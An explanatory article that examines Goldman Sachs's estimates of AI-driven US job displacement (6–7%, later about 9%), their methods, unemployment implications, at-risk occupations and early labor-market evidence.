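# Goldman Sachs's 2025 estimate that AI would displace 6–7% of US workers

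## What the note claimed and how it reached 6–7%

In August 2025 Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that artificial intelligence would displace 6–7% of US workers if firms adopted it widely. They expected most of those workers to find other jobs, and the rise in unemployment to be small and short-lived. Briggs and Dong repeated the figure in January 2026. In June 2026 Briggs raised it to about 9%, or roughly 15 million people.

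The public source for the claim is *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?*, an article that Goldman Sachs posted on its website on August 13, 2025. It summarizes a longer, unpublished note for clients, reportedly titled "Quantifying the Risks of AI-Related Job Displacement". The article gives the headline numbers but omits much of the working, including the scores that the economists gave each occupation, the score at which they counted a job as lost, and the assumptions behind the low and high ends of their range.

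Displacement means losing one's current job to automation, even if one soon finds another. A bookkeeper who loses her job in March when her firm automates the ledger, and starts work at a hospital in May, counts as displaced, although by summer she is employed and total employment is no lower. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, and an exposed job will not necessarily disappear. The productivity uplift is the total rise in output per hour that Goldman expects once firms have built AI into their regular work, about 15% over an adoption period of about ten years. The 6–7% is also a total for the whole adoption period, not the share displaced in any single year.

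### The 2023 calculation

The 6–7% figure is older than the 2025 note. In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a Goldman report on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote most of it.

The economists began with O\*NET, a database of the tasks in more than 900 US occupations. It sorts work into 39 activities, such as processing information or scheduling. After reviewing the literature on likely uses of generative AI, they judged 13 of the 39 to be exposed. O\*NET also grades each activity by difficulty on a 7-point scale, and they assumed that AI could handle anything up to level 4. In data analysis, level 4 means working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Level 6 means analyzing the cost of medical care at every US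 hospital, which they assumed AI could not do in the base case.

Next they estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could take over by averaging across its tasks, giving more weight to the important and complex ones. They set aside occupations that involve a lot of time outdoors or physical labor, on the assumption that AI could not automate them. By this measure, about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree. They estimated that AI could do about a quarter of the work across the whole economy, ranging from 46% in office and administrative jobs to 1% in building and grounds cleaning and maintenance. Other researchers' estimates, which sometimes included robots, ranged from 23% to 47%, so Goldman's was near the low end.

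All of this measures exposure, which the economists converted into displacement using a rule they adopted "for illustration". If AI could do at least half of an occupation's weighted tasks, they counted the job as likely to be substituted. Jobs with 10–49% of their tasks exposed would be complemented, meaning the worker stays and gets more done, and jobs below 10% would see little change. Under this rule, 7% of US jobs fell in the first group, 63% in the second and 30% in the third.

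The 2025 estimate derives from that 7%, which depends heavily on the 50% threshold. Hatzius and colleagues offered no evidence for choosing 50% over, say, 40%. In most of the exposed occupations, AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work, so much employment falls below the threshold, some of it probably not far below. A somewhat lower threshold could have produced a much larger number.

Any threshold for the share of exposed tasks may also not reliably predict job losses. Neil Thompson, who studies automation at MIT, argued in a 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast that the effect of partial automation depends on which tasks are automated. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the work, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer proofreaders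 on better pay. Counting exposed tasks does not distinguish these cases. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged some of this, noting that the outcome would depend on how labor demand and workloads changed in response.

### What the 2025 exercise added

In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), a podcast episode recorded on July 31, two weeks before the article appeared, Briggs said the bank's productivity forecasts "have always assumed a 6-7% displacement rate". Goldman had used that assumption in its growth forecasts for more than two years before his team spent a couple of weeks recalculating it, and he said the result was "broadly in the ballpark".

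Besides the share of exposed tasks, the new exercise assessed over 800 occupations using risk filters, including how repetitive the tasks are and how serious a mistake would be. This is an improvement in principle, because the filters bear on whether an employer would want to automate the work, not only on whether a machine could do it. Even with these filters, Goldman Sachs's estimates range from 3% to 14% depending on the assumptions, with a baseline of 6–7%. Fortune (2026) put the baseline at roughly 11 million jobs, which implies a range of about 5 million to about 24 million.

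The baseline also assumes that adoption will be gradual and that AI will remain a tool for automating tasks. In July 2025, when about 9% of US companies used AI in regular production, Briggs spoke of a transition lasting 10 to 15 years. He told Goldman Sachs that the analysis left out artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that also speeds up innovation and extends what people can do. He guessed that such systems would have more potential to replace labor.

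In the August article, Briggs and Dong also estimated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if every comparable employer in the economy adopted the uses that companies had already found for AI by mid-2025. They assumed that employment would fall in proportion to the efficiency gained, so if a tool let a call center handle the same calls with a tenth less labor, a tenth of those jobs would go. The 2.5% figure is not a low-end forecast, though readers can easily mistake it for one. If the two figures are comparable, around 60% of the baseline displacement comes from uses of AI that were not yet in place when Briggs and Dong wrote.

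### Deriving the figure from past productivity gains

In January 2026 Briggs and Dong reached 6–7% by another route, in a client note called "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?". Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, quoted the key step. The authors combined the 15% uplift with "the historical relationship between technologically driven productivity gains and job loss". In other words:

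share of workers displaced = productivity uplift × jobs lost per 1% of productivity

The formula starts with the percentage of workers who lost their jobs when earlier technologies raised output per hour by 1%. If AI raises output per hour by 15% and displaces workers at the same rate, that percentage should be about fifteen times as large. The formula does not include tasks or occupations.

Press accounts of the January note do not give the ratio, but dividing 6% and 7% by 15% gives 0.40 and 0.47, so Goldman must have used a ratio close to those values.

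In June 2026 a ratio did become public, and it was higher. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), Briggs now assumed that each 1% of technology-driven productivity raises the job destruction rate by 0.5 to 0.6 over the following two years. The job destruction rate is the share of existing jobs that end in a given period, counted before any new jobs are added. At the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝，高盛：1500万美国工人或将经历岗位转移*, reported the same ratio in percentage points. Fifteen times 0.5 is 7.5%, and fifteen times 0.6 is 9%. Briggs gave the figure to Goldman Sachs as around 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years. (The headline word "eliminate" is wrong on Goldman's own terms, since Briggs expects new jobs to absorb these workers.)

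A further note followed on October 22, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs now expected AI to displace up to 9% of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. The 3% comes from the same kind of multiplication. 赵 explained in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度* that each 1% of productivity has historically lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so a 15% gain would lower it by 3 points. Adding the two figures to get 12% displaced would be a mistake, because people whom firms never hire have no present job to lose. The headline's "one in 11" rightly excludes them.

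| Date of note | Ratio per 1% of productivity | Ratio × 15 | Figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.40–0.47 (back-calculated) | 6–7% | 6–7% |
| June 2026 | 0.5–0.6 | 7.5–9% | about 9% |
| October 2026 | 0.5–0.6, plus 0.2 for slower hiring | 7.5–9%, plus 3% | up to 9%, plus 3% |

The 9% comes from the top of the published range of ratios. The middle of that range, 0.55, gives about 8.3%, or nearly 14 million workers, so October's "up to 9%" fits the arithmetic better than June's "about 9%". The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) derived the 15 million from a ratio of "about half a percentage point", but half a point gives 7.5%, or about 12.5 million.

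### What changed between 6–7% and 9%

The revision came from a change in how Briggs measured the effects of earlier technologies, not from new expectations about AI. The uplift stayed at 15% throughout, and in January 2026 Briggs and Dong still put the amount of work AI could do at 25% of work hours, about the share Goldman had calculated in the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

According to PYMNTS, the earlier method looked at the "stock" of unemployed workers, while the new one looks at the "flow" of workers out of existing jobs. Unemployment misses many of the people who lose a job, because some find new work within weeks and others stop looking, leave the labor force and are no longer officially counted as unemployed. Zhao gave both reasons why the unemployment rate understates the shock, and the historical estimates support this. A 1% productivity gain raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points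 at its peak, but raises cumulative job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 points.

These numbers may help explain the January ratio. Fifteen times 0.4 is 6%, the bottom of the old estimate, which is roughly what one would expect if Briggs and Dong had started from unemployment and adjusted upward a little, though this is a guess. In August 2025 they had put the unemployment effect at 0.3, which would give only 4.5%, and they have not published the step between the two.

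If displacement means losing one's present job, the flow is the better measure, and the original 6–7% was probably too low for what it was meant to describe. But the new measure counts jobs that end, and the same person can lose two of them over ten years, so fifteen million displacements may involve fewer than fifteen million people.

Lichtenberg also saw a change in Briggs's language, from workers "reallocated to new positions" in June to workers displaced in October. The change matters little, because Briggs used both words for the same 9% within about a minute in the June interview.

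### How far the two methods support each other

By January 2026 the 6–7% estimate had two supports, one built up from tasks and the other drawn from economic history, but they are less independent than they look.

The 15% uplift seems to depend partly on an assumption that AI displaces about 7% of workers. In the 2023 report, Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, or roughly 15% in total. They assumed that AI would fully displace about 7% of workers, most of whom would then move to slightly less productive jobs. Without displacement, the gain fell to 1.2 points a year, or about 12% over the decade. So if the current 15% still comes from that calculation, about a fifth of it comes from assuming the displacement that the second method is meant to estimate.

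Replacing 15% with 12% in the formula shows how much the overlap matters. The result is 4.8–5.6% with the January ratio and 6–7.2% with the June ratio. These estimates are noticeably lower, but the second method would still point to displacement of several percent without relying on the first.

The threshold is the weaker support because it was meant as an illustration, and a different cut-off would have given a different answer. The 2025 recalculation also adds less than a new estimate by outsiders would. The same team did it, knowing which number its forecasts already used, and the 3–14% range is consistent with many other baselines.

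The historical ratio has more evidence behind it. 赵 described two separate estimates, one from economy-wide data and one from productivity shocks in individual industries, and both put job destruction at around 0.6 points per 1% of productivity or slightly below. But AI may not resemble the technologies behind those data. Briggs told Goldman Sachs that history has only a few examples of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, and that forecasters should be "fairly humble" in extrapolating from them. According to *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*, in the newsletter fasterplease, the January note also allowed that AI might displace more labor than past technologies did.

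The two methods have diverged since June. The threshold still gives 7%, but the historical ratio now gives 9%. The historical ratio seems to be the better guide, and its estimate depends on the assumption that AI will raise productivity by 15%. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues thought that AI could plausibly add from 0.3 to 3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over ten years, at the June ratio, that range corresponds to displacing from under 2% to as many as 18% of workers.

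## Why the authors expected the job losses to be temporary

Briggs and Dong distinguished frictional unemployment, which is temporary and arises while people move between jobs, from structural unemployment, which lasts because the economy no longer needs the workers' labor. They thought AI could cause structural unemployment if it made human input redundant in many kinds of production, but they considered this unlikely. They expected a period of frictional unemployment, as with earlier technologies. This forecast can be right only if displaced workers find jobs about as fast as AI displaces others and the economy keeps creating jobs for them.

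### How 6–7% becomes half a percentage point

The 6–7% is a ten-year total, whereas the unemployment rate measures how many people are out of work at one moment. Spread evenly, the total is 0.6–0.7% of workers a year, and most people displaced in one year would be back at work before the next year's group had all found jobs.

To estimate the rise in unemployment, Briggs and Dong used a historical rule. When technology raises productivity by 1%, the unemployment rate typically rises by 0.3 percentage points, and the effect is gone after two years. For the 15% uplift, that gives:

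15% ÷ 10 years = 1.5% a year

1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 percentage points

They rounded this to half a percentage point. *Goldman* (2025), a blog post from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, estimated that this was about 860,000 people in a workforce of 168 million.

The effect of each year's gain fades while the next one builds, so ten years of such gains raise unemployment by less than 4.5 points. If the effect climbs steadily to 0.3 points over the first year and falls steadily to zero over the second, unemployment levels off at 0.45 points above its trend. If the effect stayed at 0.3 points for the full two years and then vanished, unemployment would level off at 0.9 points above trend. The forecast therefore depends on how the effect fades as well as on its peak, and Goldman's public summary gives only the peak and the end point.

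This calculation estimates unemployment directly from productivity, without using the 6–7% figure, which is why Briggs could later raise displacement to 9% without raising the unemployment forecast much. The displacement and unemployment estimates are at least compatible. If 0.65% of workers lose their jobs each year and 0.45% are out of work at any time, the average displaced worker spends about eight months unemployed. At 9% displacement, the average would be six months. In neither case would people have to find work unusually fast.

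In January 2026, Briggs and Dong put the peak rise in unemployment at about 0.6 percentage points, or 1 million people, as Edwards reported. A rule of 0.4 instead of 0.3 would produce that figure, and Briggs's October 2026 estimates run from 0.3 to 0.4. In June 2026, he told Goldman Sachs that even with 9% of workers displaced, he expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year.

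### How much depends on speed

The ten-year adoption period matters more than any other assumption here. In July 2025 Briggs told Goldman Sachs that displacing 7% of workers within one to three years would add 2–2.5 points to the unemployment rate, a "pretty big macroeconomic shock" that would also hit spending and output. Over 10 to 15 years, the same displacement would add about half a point, or slightly less. Applying the 0.3-point rule to different periods gives similar results:

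| Adoption period | Productivity gain per year | Rise in unemployment under the rule | Briggs's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1% | 0.3 points | about 0.5 points or slightly less |
| 10 years | 1.5% | 0.45 points | about 0.5 points or slightly less |
| 3 years | 5% | 1.5 points | 2–2.5 points |
| 2 years | 7.5% | 2.25 points | 2–2.5 points |
| 1 year | 15% | up to 4.5 points | 2–2.5 points |

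Briggs's figure for a fast transition fits two years best, and a one-year transition would probably be worse than he suggested.

The January 2026 note included similar scenarios. According to fasterplease, Briggs and Dong estimated that unemployment would rise by about 1.2 points if either firms adopted AI faster than expected or AI displaced more labor than past technologies had. If both happened, the rise would be about 2.4 points, or roughly 4 million people. They still expected the rise to be temporary.

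Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found an even stronger effect of speed in an economic model. A sudden gain in efficiency cut paid hours by 4.6%, while the same gain spread over seven years cut them by about a quarter of a percent. Established firms can use AI to save labor almost at once, but they need time to expand, and new firms need time to develop products and find customers. The gap between the two results depends on how slowly firms can expand in the model, and total hours would not fall at all if they could expand instantly.

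MIT researcher Neil Thompson gave Goldman Sachs several reasons to expect a slow transition. An AI system that can do a task in principle still needs the right information, which may be in private medical records or scattered company files. It also has to be cheap enough to run at the accuracy the job requires. Large firms will automate before small ones, and many minor uses may never be worthwhile. Thompson pointed out that firms have automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that looked automatable in the 1980s.

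These are good reasons to expect a lag, but Thompson did not claim to know how long it would be. 赵 reported that by October 2026, 23% of US firms had built AI into at least some routine work, up from about 9% in July 2025. If the two figures are comparable and the pace held, every firm would be using some AI in about seven more years. That roughly matches Goldman's decade, although adoption rarely grows at a steady rate, and using some AI is much less than using it wherever it would help.

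### Where the new jobs would come from

Slow adoption keeps the number of people between jobs low, but it does not guarantee that new jobs will exist. Briggs and Dong based their expectation of new jobs on history. They wrote that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that technology has therefore driven more than 85% of job growth since then.

The figure of roughly 60% comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which measured the share of 2018 employment in job titles added since 1940. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and three co-authors compared successive editions of an index of about 30,000 job titles that Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people report. They counted a title as new when it first appeared in the index. For example, "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

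These titles are much narrower than what most people would call an occupation. An electrician who fits solar panels counts as doing new work, so the 60% figure makes the change in people's work look larger than it was. This may not matter much for Goldman's argument, since a displaced worker can take a job whether or not it is a new kind of job.

The 85% is more doubtful. It is calculated from the 60%. US employment is about 3.4 times its 1940 level, so growth since then accounts for about 70% of today's jobs, and 60 is about 85% of 70. The 85% is right only if technology created every job under a new title, but Autor and colleagues found that new titles also appeared where demand rose for other reasons, such as changes in the age of the population.

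They also distinguished two kinds of invention by matching patent text to occupations. Automation does a worker's tasks, while augmentation improves or extends what an occupation produces. Only augmentation led to new job titles. Employment grew in the occupations most exposed to augmentation and shrank in those most exposed to automation. Automation seems to have done more damage to jobs since 1980, with no matching increase in the benefit from augmentation, although the economists cautioned that their measures were too rough to settle this. So the historical argument holds for AI only if AI also augments work on a large scale.

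In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs predicted that AI would create jobs through more demand for people with AI skills, new specialties in fields such as healthcare, and more spending on services as incomes rise. About 1 million Americans work in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching jobs that emerged over the past 30 years. Another 6 million work in computer-related occupations that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago.

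The clearest new jobs so far are in building data centers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compared 319,000 of these construction jobs with 208,000 job cuts that employers had blamed on AI. But many of the construction jobs will end once the data centers are built, and a laid-off bookkeeper cannot easily become an electrician. Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, similarly said that displaced knowledge workers may be poorly suited to the technical and low-wage jobs where workers are most needed.

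### Would 5% faster job creation be enough?

Briggs also argued that the US labor market is large enough to absorb the displaced workers. He told Goldman Sachs that the market creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating jobs just 5% faster would be "more than enough". By his figures, 5% is just enough, since displacing 15 million workers over ten years means 1.5 million a year, which is exactly 5% of 30 million.

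However, the labor market has a net gain of only about 1 million jobs a year. If AI destroyed another 1.5 million a year and job creation did not speed up, the market would lose half a million jobs a year instead. Briggs expects slower hiring to reduce employment by a further 3%, which would remove about another half a million jobs a year and raise the required increase in job creation from 5% to nearly 7%.

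An increase of that size is plausible over a decade, but job creation may start too late. Briggs acknowledged this, saying the bigger question was whether it would pick up fast enough. Evidence from the computing era partly supports both the worry and the optimism. Esposito and Zhang found that from 1982 to 1998, existing US firms lost a net total of nearly 1 million jobs a year, while newly founded ones added 2.8 million. In the industries most exposed to automation, though, existing firms lost jobs before new ones added them.

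Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, doubts that new jobs will reliably replace the old ones. He told Goldman Sachs that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. By his account, creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s. Men without a college degree suffered most, and their wages and employment rate fell. Acemoglu thinks a repeat of that period, this time in office jobs, would be enough to cause limited net job losses.

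Acemoglu expects AI to cause a net loss of less than 2–4% of jobs over five years. Unlike Goldman's 6–7%, his figure counts new jobs, and Goldman expects no net loss in the long run. Even a 2% loss would mean more than 3 million fewer jobs, several times the 860,000 to 1 million extra unemployed in Goldman's baseline. Acemoglu expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing more in AI that replaces workers than in AI that helps them.

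Briggs replies that people who predict permanent job losses look only at the jobs technology destroys. This argument is stronger against forecasts of mass unemployment than against Acemoglu. Total US employment has kept growing since 1980, which favors Briggs, but some groups lost ground for decades during that growth. Autor and colleagues found that most new work since 1980 has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller share in low-paid services. Even if new jobs are plentiful, the people who lost the old ones may not be able to get them, or may earn less in them.

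### Job losses that wait for a recession

Automation has rarely been gradual, which makes the transition harder to absorb. Briggs found in the October 2026 note that firms tend to automate and cut staff when the economy slows, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers*. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as secretaries and machine operators, held steady during expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover.

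Two other Goldman economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, had reached a similar view a year earlier. They warned that AI's full effect on jobs might not show until a recession (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*). After the 2001 recession, output recovered well before employment did.

Briggs estimated that a 1% productivity gain raises unemployment by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when unemployment is already rising, for a total of 0.4 to 0.6 points instead of the usual 0.3 to 0.4. The timing of the losses could matter more. If half of AI's 15% productivity gain, and the displacement that goes with it, arrived during a two-year downturn, productivity would rise by 3.75% a year. That would be enough to add 1.5 to 2.25 points to unemployment, on top of the increase caused by the recession itself.

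This is only an illustration, and a recession may mostly bring forward job losses that would have happened anyway. Briggs still expects the transition to be manageable if the economy stays healthy. But US expansions have rarely lasted ten years, so a forecast that spreads the losses evenly over a decade probably understates the worst year. Briggs had already named a slowdown within four years as one of his main concerns in July 2025.

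### Lasting harm from temporary unemployment

Even if unemployment returns to normal within two years, many displaced workers may not recover, because the unemployment rate falls even when people take worse jobs than the ones they lost.

Mei and Jessica Rindels studied people who had lost jobs to earlier technologies, using surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans. Lichtenberg (2026) described the results in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Over the ten years after losing a job to technology, workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many moved into more routine work because the technology had also made their skills less valuable.

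Recessions widened the gap between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers. The difference in time spent unemployed grew by about three weeks, and the difference in the risk of leaving the labor force grew by five percentage points. If AI-related layoffs cluster in recessions, many of the affected workers will face these worse outcomes.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology, largely because they changed occupations more easily. Workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their jobs saw their wages grow about two percentage points more over the decade, although people who choose to retrain may differ from those who do not.

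Early results for AI look similar. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Mei's finding that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger ones took about three weeks longer. The comparison cannot show that AI caused these layoffs, since people in exposed jobs also lose them for other reasons. It is also too early to measure ten-year earnings.

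Briggs and Dong acknowledged in their January 2026 note that displaced workers could suffer significant income losses. Their forecast of a temporary effect applied to the unemployment rate, not to those losses.

### What leaving out artificial general intelligence means

All these estimates exclude artificial general intelligence. In July 2025 Briggs called it a "tail scenario" and had no strong view on how close it was. Some forecasters now expect such systems within a few years, well inside Goldman's ten-year adoption period, so the exclusion matters much more than it did.

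More capable AI would affect each part of the argument. AI that speeds up innovation could raise productivity by far more than 15%, and perhaps much faster. The 0.3-point rule comes from technologies that left plenty of work only people could do. New occupations would also help less if AI could do those jobs too. In January 2026, Briggs and Dong made their view explicitly conditional, doubting that unemployment would rise permanently as long as human labor kept "a competitive advantage in certain aspects of production".

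General-purpose AI might not put everyone out of work at once. Thompson's obstacles to adoption would still apply at first, though a sufficiently capable system might help firms overcome them. Acemoglu estimated that physical tasks make up about half of US work, and AI would need much better robots to do most of them. Many customers may also still prefer to deal with a person.

But no historical example shows how long the resulting unemployment would last. The half-point forecast therefore applies only if such systems don't arrive, or don't spread widely, during the adoption period. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that they will arrive and spread widely in that time should give Goldman's forecast at most half the weight, and would need a separate estimate for that scenario.

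## Which occupations were ranked most at risk, and what happened to them

The 6–7% is an average across the whole workforce, so some occupations could lose a far larger share of their jobs and others none. Briggs and Dong used a set of risk filters to rank more than 800 occupations and named those most and least at risk.

### How the filters work

Goldman Sachs listed four criteria: how repetitive the tasks are, what happens if AI makes a mistake, how the tasks connect, and how much the exposed tasks are worth compared with the going wage. Briggs added a fifth, human contact, in the July 2025 podcast.

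Repetitive jobs are more at risk because one tool can handle thousands of similar cases, which makes it worth buying. A worker with many different small tasks is harder to replace. Briggs told Goldman Sachs that jobs are safer where a mistake could damage a company's finances or reputation. The company will probably want a person to check the AI's output, which uses up some of the labor that AI saves.

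Neither Briggs nor the article explained how connections between tasks affect the ranking. Close connections presumably protect workers, because handing one step to AI also means passing on what they learned in earlier steps, which is harder than handing over a self-contained task.

As for value, Briggs said the risk is lower when the tasks AI could automate are worth less than the worker's core function. Automating typing would leave an architect's core function intact but eliminate a typist's job. Thompson's example of taxi drivers suggests, though, that this filter may predict pay better than it predicts job numbers.

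Briggs based the last filter partly on companies' statements that they expected to automate back-office work sooner than work with customers.

Goldman has not published the scores, so the following comparison of one high-risk and one low-risk occupation is only an illustration.

| Filter | Customer service representative | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | Many callers ask the same things (higher risk) | Dispensing is repetitive, advising patients less so (mixed) |
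| Cost of errors | Usually a refund or an annoyed customer (higher risk) | A wrong dose can kill (lower risk) |
| Links between tasks | Most calls are self-contained (higher risk) | Checking a prescription depends on the patient's other drugs (lower risk) |
| Value of exposed tasks | Answering questions is most of the job (higher risk) | Record-keeping is worth less than clinical judgment (lower risk) |
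| Human contact | Constant, but by phone or chat (mixed) | Often face to face (lower risk) |

Customer service representatives and telemarketers rank among the most threatened occupations, even though both talk to people all day. Briggs named door-to-door salespeople as relatively safe, so contact with people seems to protect a job mainly when it happens in person.

### The two ends of the ranking

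Goldman Sachs's high-risk occupations included accountants, auditors, credit analysts, administrative and legal assistants, telemarketers, customer service representatives, proofreaders, copy editors and computer programmers. The low-risk occupations were more varied and included pharmacists, radiologists, clergy, photographers, residential advisors, air traffic controllers and chief executives. Briggs also counted teachers and medical care providers among the safer occupations.

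Most of these placements make sense under the filters. Much of an air traffic controller's work is routine, for example, but an error can bring down a plane. Photographers are harder to explain, since a bad picture does little harm and AI can generate images. Perhaps they rank as safe because they have to be present at the events they photograph, such as weddings.

Briggs said it was hard to be confident about which jobs AI would replace and which it would only make more productive. He and Dong gave no public forecast of how many jobs any occupation would lose, or when. So later data can show only whether the high-risk occupations have done worse than the rest. That comparison is an imperfect test of the ranking, because call centers and technology firms were already hiring less when it appeared.

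Elsie Peng, another Goldman economist, refined the ranking in April 2026. She combined the bank's displacement score with an index, built by International Monetary Fund economists, of how far AI can assist workers without replacing them (Goldman Sachs, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost*, 2026). Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but AI is more likely to assist designers because their work is less structured and often requires site visits. On the combined measure, telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors were most at risk of being replaced. Education workers, judges and construction managers had the most to gain.

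Peng found that AI was reducing employment in occupations where it could substitute for workers and raising employment where it could assist them. This finding supports Goldman's approach better than a few striking examples do, because it comes from comparing many occupations at once. It also suggests that the 2025 filters missed an effect of demand. A tool that makes workers more productive can make their product cheaper, and if demand then grows enough, employers need more workers.

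### The early signs in 2025

In August 2025, Briggs and Dong noted that employment growth had fallen below trend in marketing consulting, graphic design, office administration and telephone call centers, amid reports that AI was reducing the need for labor. Technology's share of US employment had grown steadily for about 20 years, but it began to fall in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by mid-2025 was below its pre-pandemic trend. Briggs and Dong attributed part of the decline to technology firms correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, but thought AI had probably contributed.

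Goldman Sachs's most quoted figure was the rise in unemployment among 20- to 30-year-olds in technology occupations. Their unemployment rate had risen by almost 3 percentage points, more than the rate for technology workers overall or for other people of the same age.

Accounts differ on when this rise began. Shibu (2025), in *Is AI Stealing Jobs From Young Workers?*, dated it from the start of 2024, citing a note credited to Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius. The bank's own article gives the start of 2025, as does Rogelberg (2025), in *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers are first*, and Briggs said "since the start of the year" in July 2025. The 2025 date is better supported because it comes directly from Briggs and Goldman, but some doubt remains. Shibu described the increase as more than four times the overall one, which fits the longer period better because national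 unemployment barely moved in the first half of 2025.

The dates matter because a rise of 3 points in about six months would be very fast, and unemployment rates for small groups are noisy. But the gap remained in December 2026, when Lichtenberg reported that unemployment among young technology workers had risen slightly and was above the rate for all technology workers.

Briggs did not blame AI for most of the trouble graduates were having. He said employers in general were neither hiring nor firing much, and that people often overstated AI's part in this. George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, suggested that the young might still suffer first, because executives who expect AI to matter but don't yet know how may find it safer to hire fewer beginners than to dismiss experienced staff.

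### The August 2026 international study

In their August 19, 2026 note "Is AI Impacting Global Labor Markets?", Dong and Briggs looked for the same patterns in other rich countries. If AI caused the weakness in the US, similar industries should have weakened in those countries too.

Goldman first compared industries and found that job openings grew more slowly from the second half of 2022 in those more exposed to AI automation, especially in Germany, Australia and the US, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. Goldman then compared employment in particular industries with the earlier trend. Webindia123's *AI hiring headwinds hit white-collar roles first, spare blue-collar labour for now* (2026) reports that call center employment was 39% below trend in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Employment in software publishing, management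 consulting and advertising had also fallen sharply below trend.

A shortfall of 39% means that call centers had only 61 jobs for every 100 the old trend would have produced, not that four in ten call-center workers lost their jobs. The trend may also have been about to change, since companies have long moved call centers abroad and pushed customers toward websites. Both practices could reduce employment in all three countries even without AI.

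In the broader technology sector, employment in information and communication services had slowed in nearly all the major developed countries, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华尔街投行巨头揭露AI正悄悄吃掉这些岗位* (2026) reported that it was still near or above trend everywhere except the US. The US shortfall may therefore owe much to domestic conditions, including the hiring boom that preceded it.

Dong and Briggs also compared exposure with headcount growth in more than 800 occupations. According to 凤凰网, each 10% of exposure reduced annual growth by only 0.1 percentage points in the US, France and Canada. For entry-level workers, the reduction was more than 0.2 points in the US and more than 0.6 in Australia. If the effect is proportional, headcount in an American entry-level job with half its tasks exposed would grow just over 1 point a year more slowly than in one with none exposed, a gap of about 4%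 after three and a half years. Dong and Briggs concluded that AI's effects were clearly visible but confined to "a narrow set of industries and workers".

### Payroll records of young workers

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a much larger effect on the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to follow workers by age and occupation. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to that of young workers in less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assists workers, which fits Peng's later result. Employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay.

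Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the records to June 2026 and found that the gap had widened to 19%. They still found no similar gap for experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy.

The 19% is relative to less exposed young workers. If their employment had grown by 10%, for example, employment of exposed young workers would have fallen by about 11%. The gap is several times the roughly 4% that Goldman's entry-level estimate implies. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Goldman grouped workers by seniority, not age, and may have measured exposure differently. But the difference between them still leaves a good deal of doubt about the size of the effect.

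Fortune (2026) reported that critics challenged the payroll study as soon as it appeared. The main difficulty is that AI was not the only change after 2022. Technology firms were also cutting staff they had added in the pandemic. Brad DeLong, a Berkeley economist whom Rogelberg cited, blamed employers' uncertainty over trade policy and inflation and thought companies were using AI as a scapegoat.

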